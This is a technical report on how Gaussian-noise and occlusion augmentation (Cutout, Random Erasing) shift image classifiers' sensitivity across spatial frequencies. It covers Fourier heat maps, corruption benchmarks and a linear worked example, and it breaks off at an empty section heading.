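# How occlusion and Gaussian noise in training change an image classifier's sensitivity to different spatial frequencies

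## Spatial frequencies in images and two ways to alter training images

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for what the picture shows, such as "cat" or "truck". People who train classifiers usually alter the training pictures first, for example by flipping or cropping them, which is called data augmentation. Gaussian augmentation adds independent, normally distributed noise to every pixel, and occlusion augmentation covers or erases part of each picture. Spatial frequency is the number of times a pattern repeats across an image, so it is low for broad gradients and high for fine detail. In *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) compared the two augmentations directly and found that they leave a classifier with quite different sensitivity to low and high spatial frequencies.

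### An image as a sum of waves

A greyscale image is a grid of brightness values, one per pixel, and a colour image is three such grids. In a photograph of a cat against a clear sky, brightness changes slowly along a row of sky pixels, so a wave that rises and falls once across the whole width reproduces it closely. Along a row that crosses the fur, brightness jumps up and down every few pixels, and reproducing those jumps requires waves that repeat many times across the image. The sky therefore has almost only low spatial frequencies, while the fur has a lot of high frequencies (and some low ones, because the cat also has a light side and a dark side).

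The Fourier transform works out how much of each wave an image contains. Fleet and Jepson (2005), in *Notes on Fourier Analysis*, describe it as splitting a signal into a weighted sum of sinusoids, which are smooth, regular waves. For a square image with N pixels on a side, the version that Esteves and Makadia (2026), in *Spectrally-Guided Diffusion Noise Schedules*, use comes to

$$\hat{x}(u,v)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=0}^{N-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x(m,n)\,e^{-2\pi i(um+vn)/N}$$

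where x(m,n) is the brightness of the pixel in column m and row n, and u and v count the wave's cycles across the image and down it. The exponential is a compact way of writing a cosine wave and a sine wave together. In words: lay the wave over the image, multiply the two pixel by pixel, and add up the products. If the bright parts of the image fall on the crests of the wave, the sum is large. If the two have nothing to do with each other, the products mostly cancel. The answer is a complex number, whose size gives the strength of the wave and whose angle gives its position. The squared size is the energy, or power, of the image at that frequency.

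MIT's signal-processing lecture *2D Fourier Transforms 1* (2025) gives several examples. A wave with three cycles across and four down is a set of diagonal stripes with an overall frequency of 5, by Pythagoras, so each pair (u,v) fixes an orientation as well as a frequency. A perfectly uniform image has a single non-zero coefficient, at frequency zero, which holds the average brightness. An image that is black except for one bright pixel has the same strength at every frequency. The lecture also shows that the waves are orthogonal, meaning that no wave contains any component of another. The transform therefore loses no information, and a researcher can change one frequency, run the transform backwards and get an image that differs only in that frequency.

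The finest wave a grid of pixels can hold alternates between light and dark from one pixel to the next, so the highest frequency along either side of an image is half the number of pixels along that side. This is 16 cycles for CIFAR-10, whose images are 32×32 pixels, and 112 cycles for ImageNet at the usual 224×224.

### The energy of photographs and of noise

In photographs, low-frequency waves typically carry more energy than high-frequency ones. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, digitised six photographs of scenery from England and Greece, without buildings or roads, and found that the amplitude of the waves fell roughly as 1/f, where f is the frequency. Energy is amplitude squared, so it fell roughly as 1/f², which means a wave of 16 cycles carries about 1/256 of the energy of a wave of one cycle. Six photographs is a small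 sample, as Field admitted, and images of grass or the night sky need not follow the rule, but later work supports it as an average. Esteves and Makadia fit the same kind of curve to ImageNet pictures and put the typical exponent for natural images at about −2. Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, find that low frequencies in CIFAR-10 have orders of magnitude more variance than high ones.

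That comparison is between single waves. There are many more distinct waves at high frequency than at low, and Field pointed out that under a 1/f² law their greater number offsets the lower energy of each one when frequencies are grouped into octaves. The band from 2 to 4 cycles therefore holds about as much total energy as the band from 4 to 8, and fine detail as a whole accounts for a good part of a photograph's energy.

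Independent pixel noise behaves differently, and the single bright pixel shows why. Noise is a heap of single-pixel changes, each of random size and each contributing equally to every frequency. Since the changes are independent, their cross-terms average to zero and the energies simply add. If the noise at each pixel has mean zero and variance σ², then

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\hat{\varepsilon}(u,v)|^2=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{m,n}\sigma^2=\sigma^2$$

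and neither u nor v appears in the result. Noise of this kind has the same expected energy at every frequency, and its usual name is white noise.

The spectra of the image and the noise determine how much the noise obscures each frequency. Falck and colleagues measure this with the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the image at a given frequency divided by the variance of the noise there. Suppose the image follows the 1/f² law exactly and the noise is just strong enough to match it at 4 cycles. Then at one cycle the image is 16 times stronger than the noise, and at 16 cycles the noise is 16 times stronger than the image. As noise increases, it therefore hides fine detail such as fur long before it hides smooth areas such as sky. This is why researchers call pixel noise a "high-frequency" corruption even though its spectrum is flat. Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective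 on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, say they use "high" and "low" relative to natural images.

### Classifiers, and what augmentation does to their training images

The classifiers in this literature are mostly convolutional neural networks, which are built from filters. A filter is a small grid of numbers, called weights, that slides over the image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels beneath it at each position. A filter whose weights are all positive averages neighbouring pixels, so it preserves gradual changes across the image and blurs abrupt ones. A filter whose weights alternate in sign does roughly the reverse, responding to abrupt changes and suppressing gradual ones. The first layer applies many filters to the image, later layers apply more filters to the results, and the last layer produces one score per class. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on a set of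 labelled images, so the frequencies that the filters pass depend on those images.

The aim is to train a model that also labels new images correctly. Lewy and Mańdziuk (2021), in *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies*, call this generalisation, and the failure to achieve it overfitting. A large network can come close to memorising its training set, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images in ten classes. Augmentation creates more examples from the existing ones with almost no extra work. The standard method for CIFAR-10 is to pad each image by four pixels on every side, take a random 32×32 crop and mirror it half the time. In the rest of this report, the baseline model is one trained with only these flips and crops.

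**Gaussian augmentation** adds random noise to images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Each training step draws a noise level σ uniformly between 0 and a chosen maximum. It then adds to every pixel an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. Because σ can be close to zero, the model still trains on some nearly clean images. Yin and colleagues used a maximum of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on ImageNet. On the 0 to 255 scale, a standard deviation of 0.1 is about 25 steps, which is visible as grain, and 0.4 is about 100, which is severe. Clipping makes the noise spectrum slightly less flat, because a pixel that is already white cannot get any brighter.

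**Cutout** is the best-known form of occlusion augmentation. DeVries and Taylor (2017) introduced it in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* to imitate objects partly hidden behind others. The procedure picks a random pixel, centres a square W pixels wide on it, and sets each colour channel inside the square to that channel's mean over the data set, leaving the rest of the image unchanged. DeVries and Taylor describe filling the square with zeros, which is equivalent because they first shift the data to have a mean of zero.

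A square of W=16 wholly inside a CIFAR-10 image covers 256 of its 1,024 pixels, or 25 per cent. The W=60 that Lopes and colleagues chose for one ImageNet model covers about 7 per cent of a 224×224 image. These are upper limits, because only the square's centre has to lie inside the image and the rest may extend past the edge. With W=16 on CIFAR-10, the share covered averages about 19 per cent and drops to about 6 per cent when the centre falls in a corner. DeVries and Taylor found that letting the square extend past the edge was critical to good results. They attribute this to the network's need for some examples in which most of the picture is visible, and they got similar results by keeping the square inside the image and applying it only half the time. Accuracy on held-out images rose with the width of the square up to an optimum and then fell, eventually below the baseline. The best width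 was 16 for CIFAR-10 but 8 for CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of image in a hundred classes.

**Random Erasing** is the variant with random shape and fill. *Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2017) leaves half of the images unchanged and erases a rectangle from each of the others. The rectangle covers 2 to 40 per cent of the image's area, has a height-to-width ratio between 0.3 and about 3.3, and must fit inside the image. Each erased pixel gets its own random value. Filling with the mean colour worked about equally well, and both beat solid black and solid white. The two fills still differ in frequency content, because a random fill adds a patch of white noise to the image and a constant fill does not. Random Erasing is still in common use. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) lists it among the augmentations used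 to train the top image-classification checkpoints in PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks.

### Common corruptions and the puzzle of 2019

Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that a model labels correctly, is a poor guide to its accuracy on images taken in fog or with a cheap camera. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a standard test of robustness to such corruptions. It applies 15 algorithmic corruptions to the ImageNet validation images: three kinds of noise, four of blur, four weather-like effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four digital ones, including contrast change and JPEG compression. Each corruption has five severities, which makes 75 versions of every image. CIFAR-10-C is a smaller counterpart. Work on corruption robustness still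 relies on benchmarks of this kind, and *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes data augmentation as a dominant direction in the field.

The usual summary score is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Write E(s,c) for a model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and E_ref(s,c) for the error rate of some reference model on the same images. Then

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E(s,c)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,c)},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\mathrm{CE}_c$$

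A lower score is better. The division keeps the harder corruptions from dominating the average. Hendrycks and Dietterich used AlexNet, a network from 2012, as the reference, but remarked that "any baseline will do", so scores from different papers may not be comparable. Lopes and colleagues mostly divide by their own flip-and-crop baseline. On ImageNet they also prefer a version with 12 corruptions, because the released files were JPEG-compressed an extra time, which alters the corruptions. The same ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, scores 0.753 with AlexNet as the reference and 1.00 with the flip-and-crop baseline.

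Hendrycks and Dietterich also discouraged training on the test corruptions, since the test is meant to measure how a model performs on corruptions it has not been trained on. They allowed other distortions, such as uniform noise. Gaussian augmentation does not fit this guidance well, because Gaussian noise is one of the 15 corruptions.

Lopes and colleagues trained a baseline model on CIFAR-10 using a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network that was strong for its day. It reached 96.2 per cent clean accuracy. Cutout with a 16-pixel square raised that to 97.0 per cent and barely changed the mCE, which was 1.002. Gaussian augmentation lowered the mCE to 0.887, meaning that the average error across corruptions was about 11 per cent lower than the baseline's, but clean accuracy fell to 94.1 per cent. Nearly all of the improvement in mCE came from the three noise corruptions, and the score on the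 other twelve was 0.995. On ImageNet, Cutout did not help a ResNet-50, which reached 76.2 per cent clean accuracy against 76.4 for the baseline, while Gaussian augmentation again lowered both the mCE and clean accuracy. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026), which adds noise to whole training images, also reports lower accuracy at the higher noise intensities.

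This is surprising because the two methods seem similar. Both destroy some of the information in an image and keep its label, so one might expect either to help a model classify damaged images. Some researchers had already argued that accuracy and robustness are inherently at odds. Lopes and colleagues doubted this and devised Patch Gaussian, which adds noise only inside a random square, to achieve both. To find out what the augmentations had changed inside the models, they used the Fourier heat map of Yin and colleagues, which shows how sensitive a model is to noise at each spatial frequency.

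## Measuring sensitivity one frequency at a time

A Fourier heat map is a grid in which each cell stands for one wave pattern. To fill in a cell, the experimenter adds that wave to every test image at a fixed strength and records the model's error rate. The model is sensitive to the frequencies whose cells have high error.

### Building the map

Yin and colleagues start from a set of basis images, one for each frequency. The basis image U with indices i and j is a single wave, with i cycles in one direction and j in the other. Its Fourier transform is nonzero only at position (i,j) and at the mirror-image position across the centre, because a real-valued wave always occupies both. They scale every basis image to have norm 1, meaning the squares of its pixel values add up to 1.

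MIT-LL Responsible AI's *rai_toolbox.augmentations.fourier.generate_fourier_bases*, the manual page for a function that makes these images, shows the full set for a 3×3 pixel grid. In one image, every row is 0.33, 0.12, −0.46, which forms a wave running across the image. The image for frequency zero is 0.33 at all nine pixels. The set has only five images because mirror-image positions share a wave. For the same reason, a 32×32 grid has 514 distinct waves for its 1,024 positions. The function also lets the user shift the wave's crests sideways, which the definition of U does not specify.

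For a test image X, the perturbed image is

$$\tilde{X}_{i,j}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

where v is the norm of the added wave and r is +1 or −1, chosen at random. Changing the sign swaps crests and troughs, so about half of the test images get bright stripes where the other half get dark ones. Yin and colleagues perturb the three colour channels independently. If each channel draws its own sign, all three agree only a quarter of the time, and the stripes are usually coloured.

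The model then classifies the perturbed images, and its error rate goes into cell (i,j). For CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues averaged over 1,000 random test images. For ImageNet, they used the whole validation set but showed only the central 63×63 cells, which cover frequencies up to 31 of a possible 112 cycles in each direction. Frequency zero is at the centre of the plot, with low frequencies around it and high ones towards the edges and corners. The direction from the centre gives the orientation of the stripes. The perturbation for the centre cell has no stripes, because a wave of frequency zero makes each channel uniformly lighter or darker.

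A second version of the map looks inside the network. Let z_h(X) be the output of layer h for image X, written as a long list of numbers. The layer's heat map is the average norm of the change in that output over n images:

$$Z_h[i,j]=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\left\|z_h(X^{(\ell)})-z_h(\tilde{X}^{(\ell)}_{i,j})\right\|$$

This version needs no labels, and it picks up changes that are too small to alter the model's answer. Yin and colleagues computed it at five depths of a Wide ResNet, from the first convolutional layer to the final class scores. Comparing two models this way requires care because the units are arbitrary. Doubling a layer's outputs and halving the weights that follow usually leaves the classifier's answers unchanged, but it doubles every value in that layer's map.

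### How large the added wave is

Yin and colleagues set v to 4 on CIFAR-10 and 15.7 on ImageNet. Dividing a norm by the square root of the number of pixels, which for a square image is its width, gives the typical change per pixel. The table shows this change for one colour channel beside the strongest noise that Yin and colleagues used in Gaussian augmentation.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
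| Width of image in pixels | 32 | 224 |
| Norm of the added wave, v | 4 | 15.7 |
| Typical (root mean square) change per pixel | 0.125 | 0.07 |
| Maximum noise level in training, σ | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Total norm of that noise | 3.2 | 90 |
| Size of that noise along one wave | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Added wave relative to noise along one wave | 40 times | 39 times |

The last two rows follow from the flat spectrum of pixel noise, which has a typical size of σ along any one wave. The test wave is about 40 times larger and has about 1,600 times the energy. On CIFAR-10, its norm is larger even than that of the training noise as a whole. Most training images also have less noise than the table suggests, since σ is usually below its maximum. A model trained this way has therefore never encountered a disturbance like the ones in the heat map. Its low error at high frequencies in the map shows that it has generalised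 from noise spread over all frequencies to noise concentrated in one.

The cells of a map look alike if v is so small that the model gets nearly everything right, or so large that it gets nearly everything wrong. On ImageNet, some waves bring accuracy below 30 per cent at a norm of 15.7, and at 24 some bring it below 10 per cent, although a person can still tell what is in the picture. Yin and colleagues repeated the ImageNet maps at a norm of 40 and found error rates of at least 95 per cent over a large area around the centre.

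### Why waves suit convolutional networks

One could disturb an image in many other ways, for instance one pixel at a time. The argument for waves comes from the way a convolutional filter slides over the image, which amounts to adding up shifted and weighted copies of it. Shifted copies of a wave always add up to a wave of the same frequency, so the filter can change a wave's strength and position but cannot turn it into a different wave. Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, rely on the general form of this fact, the convolution theorem: convolution in pixels is multiplication in frequencies. Take a filter that averages three neighbouring pixels along a row of 32. It multiplies a wave of k cycles by

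$$\frac{1+2\cos(2\pi k/32)}{3}$$

which is 1 at frequency zero, about 0.8 at 4 cycles and −1/3 at 16. The factor varies smoothly with k, and this helps to explain why neighbouring cells of a heat map tend to have similar values.

Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, extended the argument to stacks of convolutional layers with nothing nonlinear between them. They proved that, among inputs of a given size, the one that changes the output most is always a single wave, suitably weighted across the colour channels. The proof still holds when the stack has skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, or normalisation layers, which only rescale at test time. But a filter that moves two pixels at a time mixes frequencies that differ by 16 cycles on a 32-pixel grid, and the input that changes the output most is then a combination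 of up to four waves.

Real classifiers depart from these assumptions. Most of their layers are followed by a nonlinear function, commonly one that sets negative values to zero, which turns a pure wave into a mixture of several. Many also use max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. They usually pad the image's borders with zeros, whereas the proof assumes the image wraps around from one edge to the opposite one. Tsuzuku and Sato accept that the linear approximation may not hold well for deep networks. The theorem also doesn't identify which frequency harms the classifier most. Godfrey and colleagues argue that the training images determine this, because training with a penalty on large weights shrinks the weights for frequencies that carry little energy in the data.

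The case for using waves therefore rests partly on experiments, which support it fairly well. Tsuzuku and Sato tested four convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 by adding the most damaging wave they could find for each, limiting the change at any pixel to 10/255. The wave changed the predicted label for 82 per cent of images with a Wide ResNet and for 51 to 72 per cent with the others, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for random noise under the same limit. Setting a single pixel to full brightness changed almost no labels, even though that change has a norm of up to 1 per channel and the wave's is only about 0.9. Networks without convolution mostly lacked this sensitivity to particular waves, as we would expect if the architecture causes it.

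These are results for the worst wave, picked after trying them all, and there are exceptions. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the worst wave changed less than 1 per cent of labels for three of the four networks, even at three times the strength. (Anyone comparing the two sets of maps should also know that Tsuzuku and Sato put high frequencies in the centre, the reverse of the usual layout.)

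### Measures that need no noise size

Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, avoid the choice of v by using gradients. The gradient of the model's loss with respect to the image gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. They show that the Fourier transform of this gradient gives the same information for each wave. Their procedure squares the size of each coefficient, adds up the squares in rings around frequency zero, and divides by the total:

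$$P_k=\frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k}|F(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\ge 1}|F(u,v)|^2}$$

Here F is the transformed gradient and r(u,v) is a coefficient's distance from the centre, rounded to a whole number. Averaging over 1,000 validation images gives one curve per model. This takes much less compute than a heat map because one gradient per image covers every frequency.

The two methods broadly agree for ordinary models. CIFAR-10 models come out most sensitive to high frequencies, and models of SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, to low ones. When Krishnamachari and colleagues added single waves to the same test sets, the errors followed a similar pattern. The results differ more for noise training. Krishnamachari and colleagues find that it shifts sensitivity only slightly towards low frequencies, while Yin and colleagues describe a dramatic gain in robustness at high frequencies.

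Part of that disagreement may come from what each method measures. P_k is a share, so if noise training made a model half as sensitive at every frequency, the heat map would show fewer errors but the curve of P_k would not change. A gradient also describes only the effect of very small changes, whereas a wave of norm 4 is a large change. The rings also differ in size. The ring at 16 cycles has about four times as many coefficients as the one at 4 cycles, so the curve would rise towards high frequencies even if a model were equally sensitive to every wave. This probably explains part of the CIFAR-10 result.

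A third approach keeps absolute sizes. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) search within one band of frequencies for the smallest change that makes the model switch its answer. The norm of that change is called the margin, and a small margin means high sensitivity. ImageNet models had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies, while a CIFAR-10 model's margins were roughly even. When the researchers used random patterns instead of waves of particular frequencies, the differences disappeared.

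The ImageNet result conflicts less than it seems to with Yin and colleagues' finding that a baseline model is highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Their main ImageNet map stops at 31 cycles out of 112, so the frequencies that look high on it are low to middling on the full scale. Tsuzuku and Sato also found ImageNet networks most sensitive in the middle range and relatively robust at the top. The difference at the very lowest frequencies is harder to explain. It probably matters that a margin comes from a deliberate search for the worst change, while a heat map cell comes from a fixed wave with a random sign.

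### Objections to the method

One of the three reviewers who assessed the paper by Yin and colleagues for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, wrote that the fixed norms of 4 and 15.7 were not well motivated and asked what happens when v changes. The same reviewer questioned the use of Fourier analysis because it assumes stationarity, meaning that the statistics of an image are the same in every part of it, and because it is normally used to study linear systems. The conference accepted the paper, although the reply from Yin and colleagues did not completely satisfy this reviewer.

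Repeating the test at several norms would address the complaint about the choice of norm. The extra ImageNet maps at norm 40 do this to a small extent. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) goes further with models that answer questions about images, adding low-frequency, high-frequency or full-spectrum noise at five strengths from 1/255 to 16/255. About half of the answers changed in every band, so those models were not clearly more sensitive to any one band. Critical band masking, a technique from research on human vision, also varies the strength of the noise within each band. An arbitrary norm is also less of a problem when two models are compared at the same norm. *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) used v = 4 for both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, whose images are the same size, and found that only the CIFAR-10 model was sensitive to high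 frequencies. It is hard to see how the choice of v could create such a difference, though it might exaggerate or hide one.

Each cell of a heat map correctly measures the network's response to one wave, even though the network is nonlinear, because the value comes from running the actual network. The cells may not predict the effect of a mixture of waves, such as real camera noise, because a nonlinear network's response to a mixture need not follow from its responses to the separate waves. Testing mixtures directly is safer. *Same Answer, Different Representations* does this, as does *The Shape of Events* (2026), which adds random noise concentrated around one frequency and plots ImageNet accuracy as that frequency moves from low to high.

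Waves suit convolutional filters because the filters treat all positions alike, but this only partly answers the stationarity objection. Photographs vary by position, with sky usually at the top and the main object often near the middle. Because each wave covers the whole image evenly, a heat map doesn't show where in the image a model is sensitive. This is a limitation because occlusion, one of the methods being compared, changes only one part of the image.

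Adding waves of equal norm also disturbs high frequencies more, relative to the image's own content. By the 1/f rule, a photograph's wave at 16 cycles is only about a sixteenth as strong as its wave at one cycle, so the same v causes a relative change about 16 times as large at 16 cycles. A model that fails whenever the added wave is more than ten times as strong as the image's own has the same relative threshold at every frequency, but its heat map could still show low error in the centre and high error everywhere else, much like a baseline model's. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) defines a signal-to-noise ratio for each ring of frequencies, and one could choose v to keep that ratio constant.

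Giving the waves equal norm at every frequency is reasonable for predicting the effects of camera noise, which has a roughly flat spectrum, but misleading for determining which parts of an image are informative to a model. This problem applies to comparisons between cells of one map. If two models are tested on the same images with the same wave, any difference between them in that cell comes from the models. Most of the claims about Cutout and Gaussian augmentation are comparisons between models.

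### The heat map in current research

Researchers still use the method in much the form it had in 2019. Ueno, Hayashi and Kato (2026), in *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, applied it to pruned networks, from which they had removed 90 per cent of the weights to make the models smaller. For each cell of a CIFAR-10 map they computed the percentage rise in error over the unpruned network:

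$$D_{i,j}=\frac{E_{\mathrm{pruned}}(i,j)-E_{\mathrm{dense}}(i,j)}{E_{\mathrm{dense}}(i,j)}\times 100$$

Ueno and colleagues then averaged D over a low band, where |i|+|j| is at most 8, and a high band containing all other frequencies. One established pruning method raised error by 9.5 per cent in the low band and 3.8 per cent in the high band, while their own method raised it by 1.9 and 0.1 per cent. These are percentages of the unpruned network's error, so a large percentage can mean very few additional mistakes when that error is small. They do not give the norm of the wave, so their values are hard to compare with those from other studies.

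The field uses the word "low" loosely, so a finding about "low frequencies" in one paper can concern waves that count as medium in another. The boundary above, |i|+|j| ≤ 8, encloses a diamond of 145 cells around the centre. A wave with 8 cycles across and none down counts as low, while one with 5 across and 4 down counts as high, although its overall frequency is only 6.4. Krishnamachari and colleagues use circles and divide the range into thirds, so their low band ends at about 5 cycles for an image of this size.

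*FastDINOv2* (2025) presents heat maps for versions of DINOv2, a transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches instead of sliding filters over it. Tsuzuku and Sato's theorem gives no reason to expect single waves to be especially damaging to a transformer, so here the heat map is a purely empirical test. The paper's faster training scheme markedly reduced error near the centre of the map and increased it at some middle-to-high frequencies.

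## Why Gaussian noise makes a model discount fine detail

A model trained with Gaussian augmentation makes far fewer errors than the baseline model on images with an added high-frequency wave, but somewhat more on images with an added wave of very low frequency. This happens because the high-frequency waves in a photograph are faint and the low-frequency ones are strong, so pixel noise hides the high frequencies at much lower noise levels. Training shifts the model's weights away from the hidden frequencies. For a linear model, which classifies by a weighted sum, a short formula gives the size of this shift.

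### A worked example with two frequencies

This example is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a model has to tell cats from trucks, and all it receives from each image is the strength of two waves, one of low and one of high frequency. For wave k the strength is

$$x_k=\pm a_k+\text{natural variation of variance }v_k$$

with a plus sign for cats and a minus sign for trucks. The label signal a_k is the part that depends on the class. The natural variation covers everything else that differs from one cat or truck picture to the next, such as lighting and pose. The model multiplies each strength by a weight, adds the results, and answers "cat" if the score is positive. If the two waves vary independently and each also receives training noise of variance s², the weights with the lowest average squared error satisfy

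$$w_k\propto\frac{a_k}{v_k+s^2}$$

The model gives a wave a large weight if it differs reliably between the classes and a small one if it varies a lot for other reasons. Noise adds to that variation. Only the ratio of the two weights matters, since doubling both leaves every answer unchanged.

In a two-wave example, the low wave has a = 1 and v = 1, and the high wave has a = 0.1 and v = 0.01. Under the 1/f² rule, these could be waves of 1 and 10 cycles. The high wave's signal is ten times weaker, but the standard deviation of its natural variation is also ten times smaller, so the two waves are equally informative. Without noise, the weights are 1 and 10, and each wave contributes a_k w_k = 1 to a typical cat's score, half of the total.

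Adding noise with s² = 0.09 raises the variance of the low wave only from 1 to 1.09, but raises that of the high wave tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.10. The weights become about 0.92 for the low wave and 1.0 for the high wave, and the low wave accounts for 90 per cent of the decision.

We can compare the two models' sensitivity by dividing each weight by the total signal, the sum of a_k w_k. This gives the effect of a disturbance of size 1 relative to a typical cat's score. Sensitivity to the high wave falls from 5 to about 0.98, and sensitivity to the low wave rises from 0.5 to about 0.90. The low wave's sensitivity rises even though its weight fell slightly, because the total signal has lost most of the high wave's contribution. The same disturbance to the low wave therefore changes more answers.

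If the natural variation follows a normal distribution, the error rates follow as well:

| | Trained without noise | Trained with noise, s² = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, low and high | 1 and 10 | 0.92 and 1.0 |
| Share of the decision from the low wave | 50% | 90% |
| Sensitivity, low and high | 0.5 and 5 | 0.90 and 0.98 |
| Accuracy on clean images | 92% | 86% |
| Accuracy on images with the training noise | 73% | 84% |
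| Error after adding ±1 to the low wave | 13% | 24% |
| Error after adding ±1 to the high wave | 50% | 25% |

The last two rows amount to a two-cell heat map. The example also reproduces the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness to noise that Lopes and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

### Noise as a penalty on weights

There is another way to get the same result. Because the noise has mean zero and is independent of the image, its effect on the average squared error of a linear model reduces to one extra term:

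$$\mathbb{E}\big(y-w\cdot(x+\varepsilon)\big)^2=\mathbb{E}\big(y-w\cdot x\big)^2+s^2\sum_k w_k^2$$

where y is the correct answer, +1 or −1. The extra term is a penalty on large weights, which statisticians call ridge regression and neural-network researchers call weight decay. It treats all frequencies alike. But the high wave needs a weight of 10 to contribute what the low wave contributes with a weight of 1, so without any adjustment it would incur 100 of the 101 units of penalty. Training reduces the penalty most cheaply by cutting that weight.

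Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, extended this to nonlinear networks. For small noise, minimising the squared error on noisy inputs is equivalent to minimising the ordinary error plus

$$\frac{s^2}{2n}\sum_{q}\sum_{k}\sum_{i}\left(\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_i}\right)^2_{x=x^q}$$

where q runs over the n training examples, k over the outputs and i over the inputs, and the error itself carries a factor of ½. The derivative is the rate at which an output changes when one pixel changes, so noise makes training favour networks whose outputs are flat around the training images. In a linear model the derivatives are the weights, which gives back the penalty above. Bishop derived a similar penalty for cross-entropy, the family of loss functions that classifiers normally use. There each squared derivative is divided by y(1−y), with y between 0 and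 1. If the output comes from the usual S-shaped function, this works out as a penalty on the slope of the raw score, and the penalty is heaviest for images the model is unsure about.

The equivalence holds only for small noise, because Bishop drops the higher terms of a series expansion. Gaussian augmentation draws σ uniformly from 0 to a maximum, so the average variance is a third of the maximum squared. For a linear model, a maximum of 0.1 is therefore equivalent to a constant σ of about 0.06, and a maximum of 0.4 to about 0.23. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, 0.06 is arguably small, but 0.23 is large enough to make the approximation doubtful for the ImageNet model of Yin and colleagues, whose maximum was 0.4.

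Researchers still use the result and have extended it. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) restates it for models that fit their training points. *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (Dhifallah and Lu, 2021) analyses a random feature model, a network with a fixed random first layer and trained output weights. It shows that Gaussian noise amounts to a weighted ridge penalty as the number of noisy copies of each example grows. *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* (2022) lists the penalty matrix for several augmentations in a linear setting. For Gaussian noise, the matrix is s² times the identity, so the penalty is the same in every direction. The argument does not carry over to occlusion, because the matrix for a random cutout depends on the covariance of the data.

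In a deep network, many different sets of weights can produce the same output slope, so penalising the slope differs from ordinary weight decay. More weight decay did not substitute for noise when Lopes and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. With ten times the usual weight decay, clean accuracy fell from 76.4 to 74.9 per cent and the mean corruption error (mCE) was 1.02, slightly worse than the baseline's. Gaussian augmentation lowered the mCE to 0.898.

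### Earlier evidence from autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, and a denoising autoencoder is trained to reproduce the clean input from a damaged copy. Training uses no labels, which makes it easier to isolate how noise affects the learned filters.

Pretorius, Kroon and Kamper (2018), in *Learning Dynamics of Linear Denoising Autoencoders*, solved the linear case exactly. They split the data into independent directions of variation. For a direction of variance λ, trained with noise of variance ε on the same scale, the network learns to multiply the input by

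$$w^*=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\varepsilon}$$

With ε = 0.09, a direction of variance 1 keeps 92 per cent of its strength and a direction of variance 0.01 keeps 10 per cent. Noise reduced the two weights in the example by the same factors. Pretorius and colleagues describe noise as weight decay that adapts to each direction of the data. Their theory's predictions matched simulations exactly and training on MNIST and CIFAR-10 approximately. Autoencoders with nonlinear layers behaved in a qualitatively similar way.

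If the statistics of photographs are the same at every position, their directions of variation are approximately waves. Variance falls as frequency rises, so the low-variance directions that the autoencoder learns to ignore are the high frequencies.

Experiments with nonlinear autoencoders are consistent with this, though less precisely. *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks* (Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli, 2014) found that small autoencoders trained on 10,000 MNIST digits learned features covering larger local parts of the digits as the input noise increased. *Scheduled denoising autoencoders* (Geras and Sutton, 2014) found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where light corruption gave many noisy-looking filters and a few very local edge detectors, while heavy corruption gave coarser features.

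A large filter can contain fine stripes, so it is not necessarily a low-frequency one. Geras and Sutton also used masking noise, which sets randomly chosen pixels to zero. They explain the coarse features by the need to fill in missing pixels from more distant parts of the image, a different mechanism from the one in the linear example. The exact result of Pretorius and colleagues therefore supports the frequency account better than the pictures of filters do.

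### The heat maps of noise-trained classifiers

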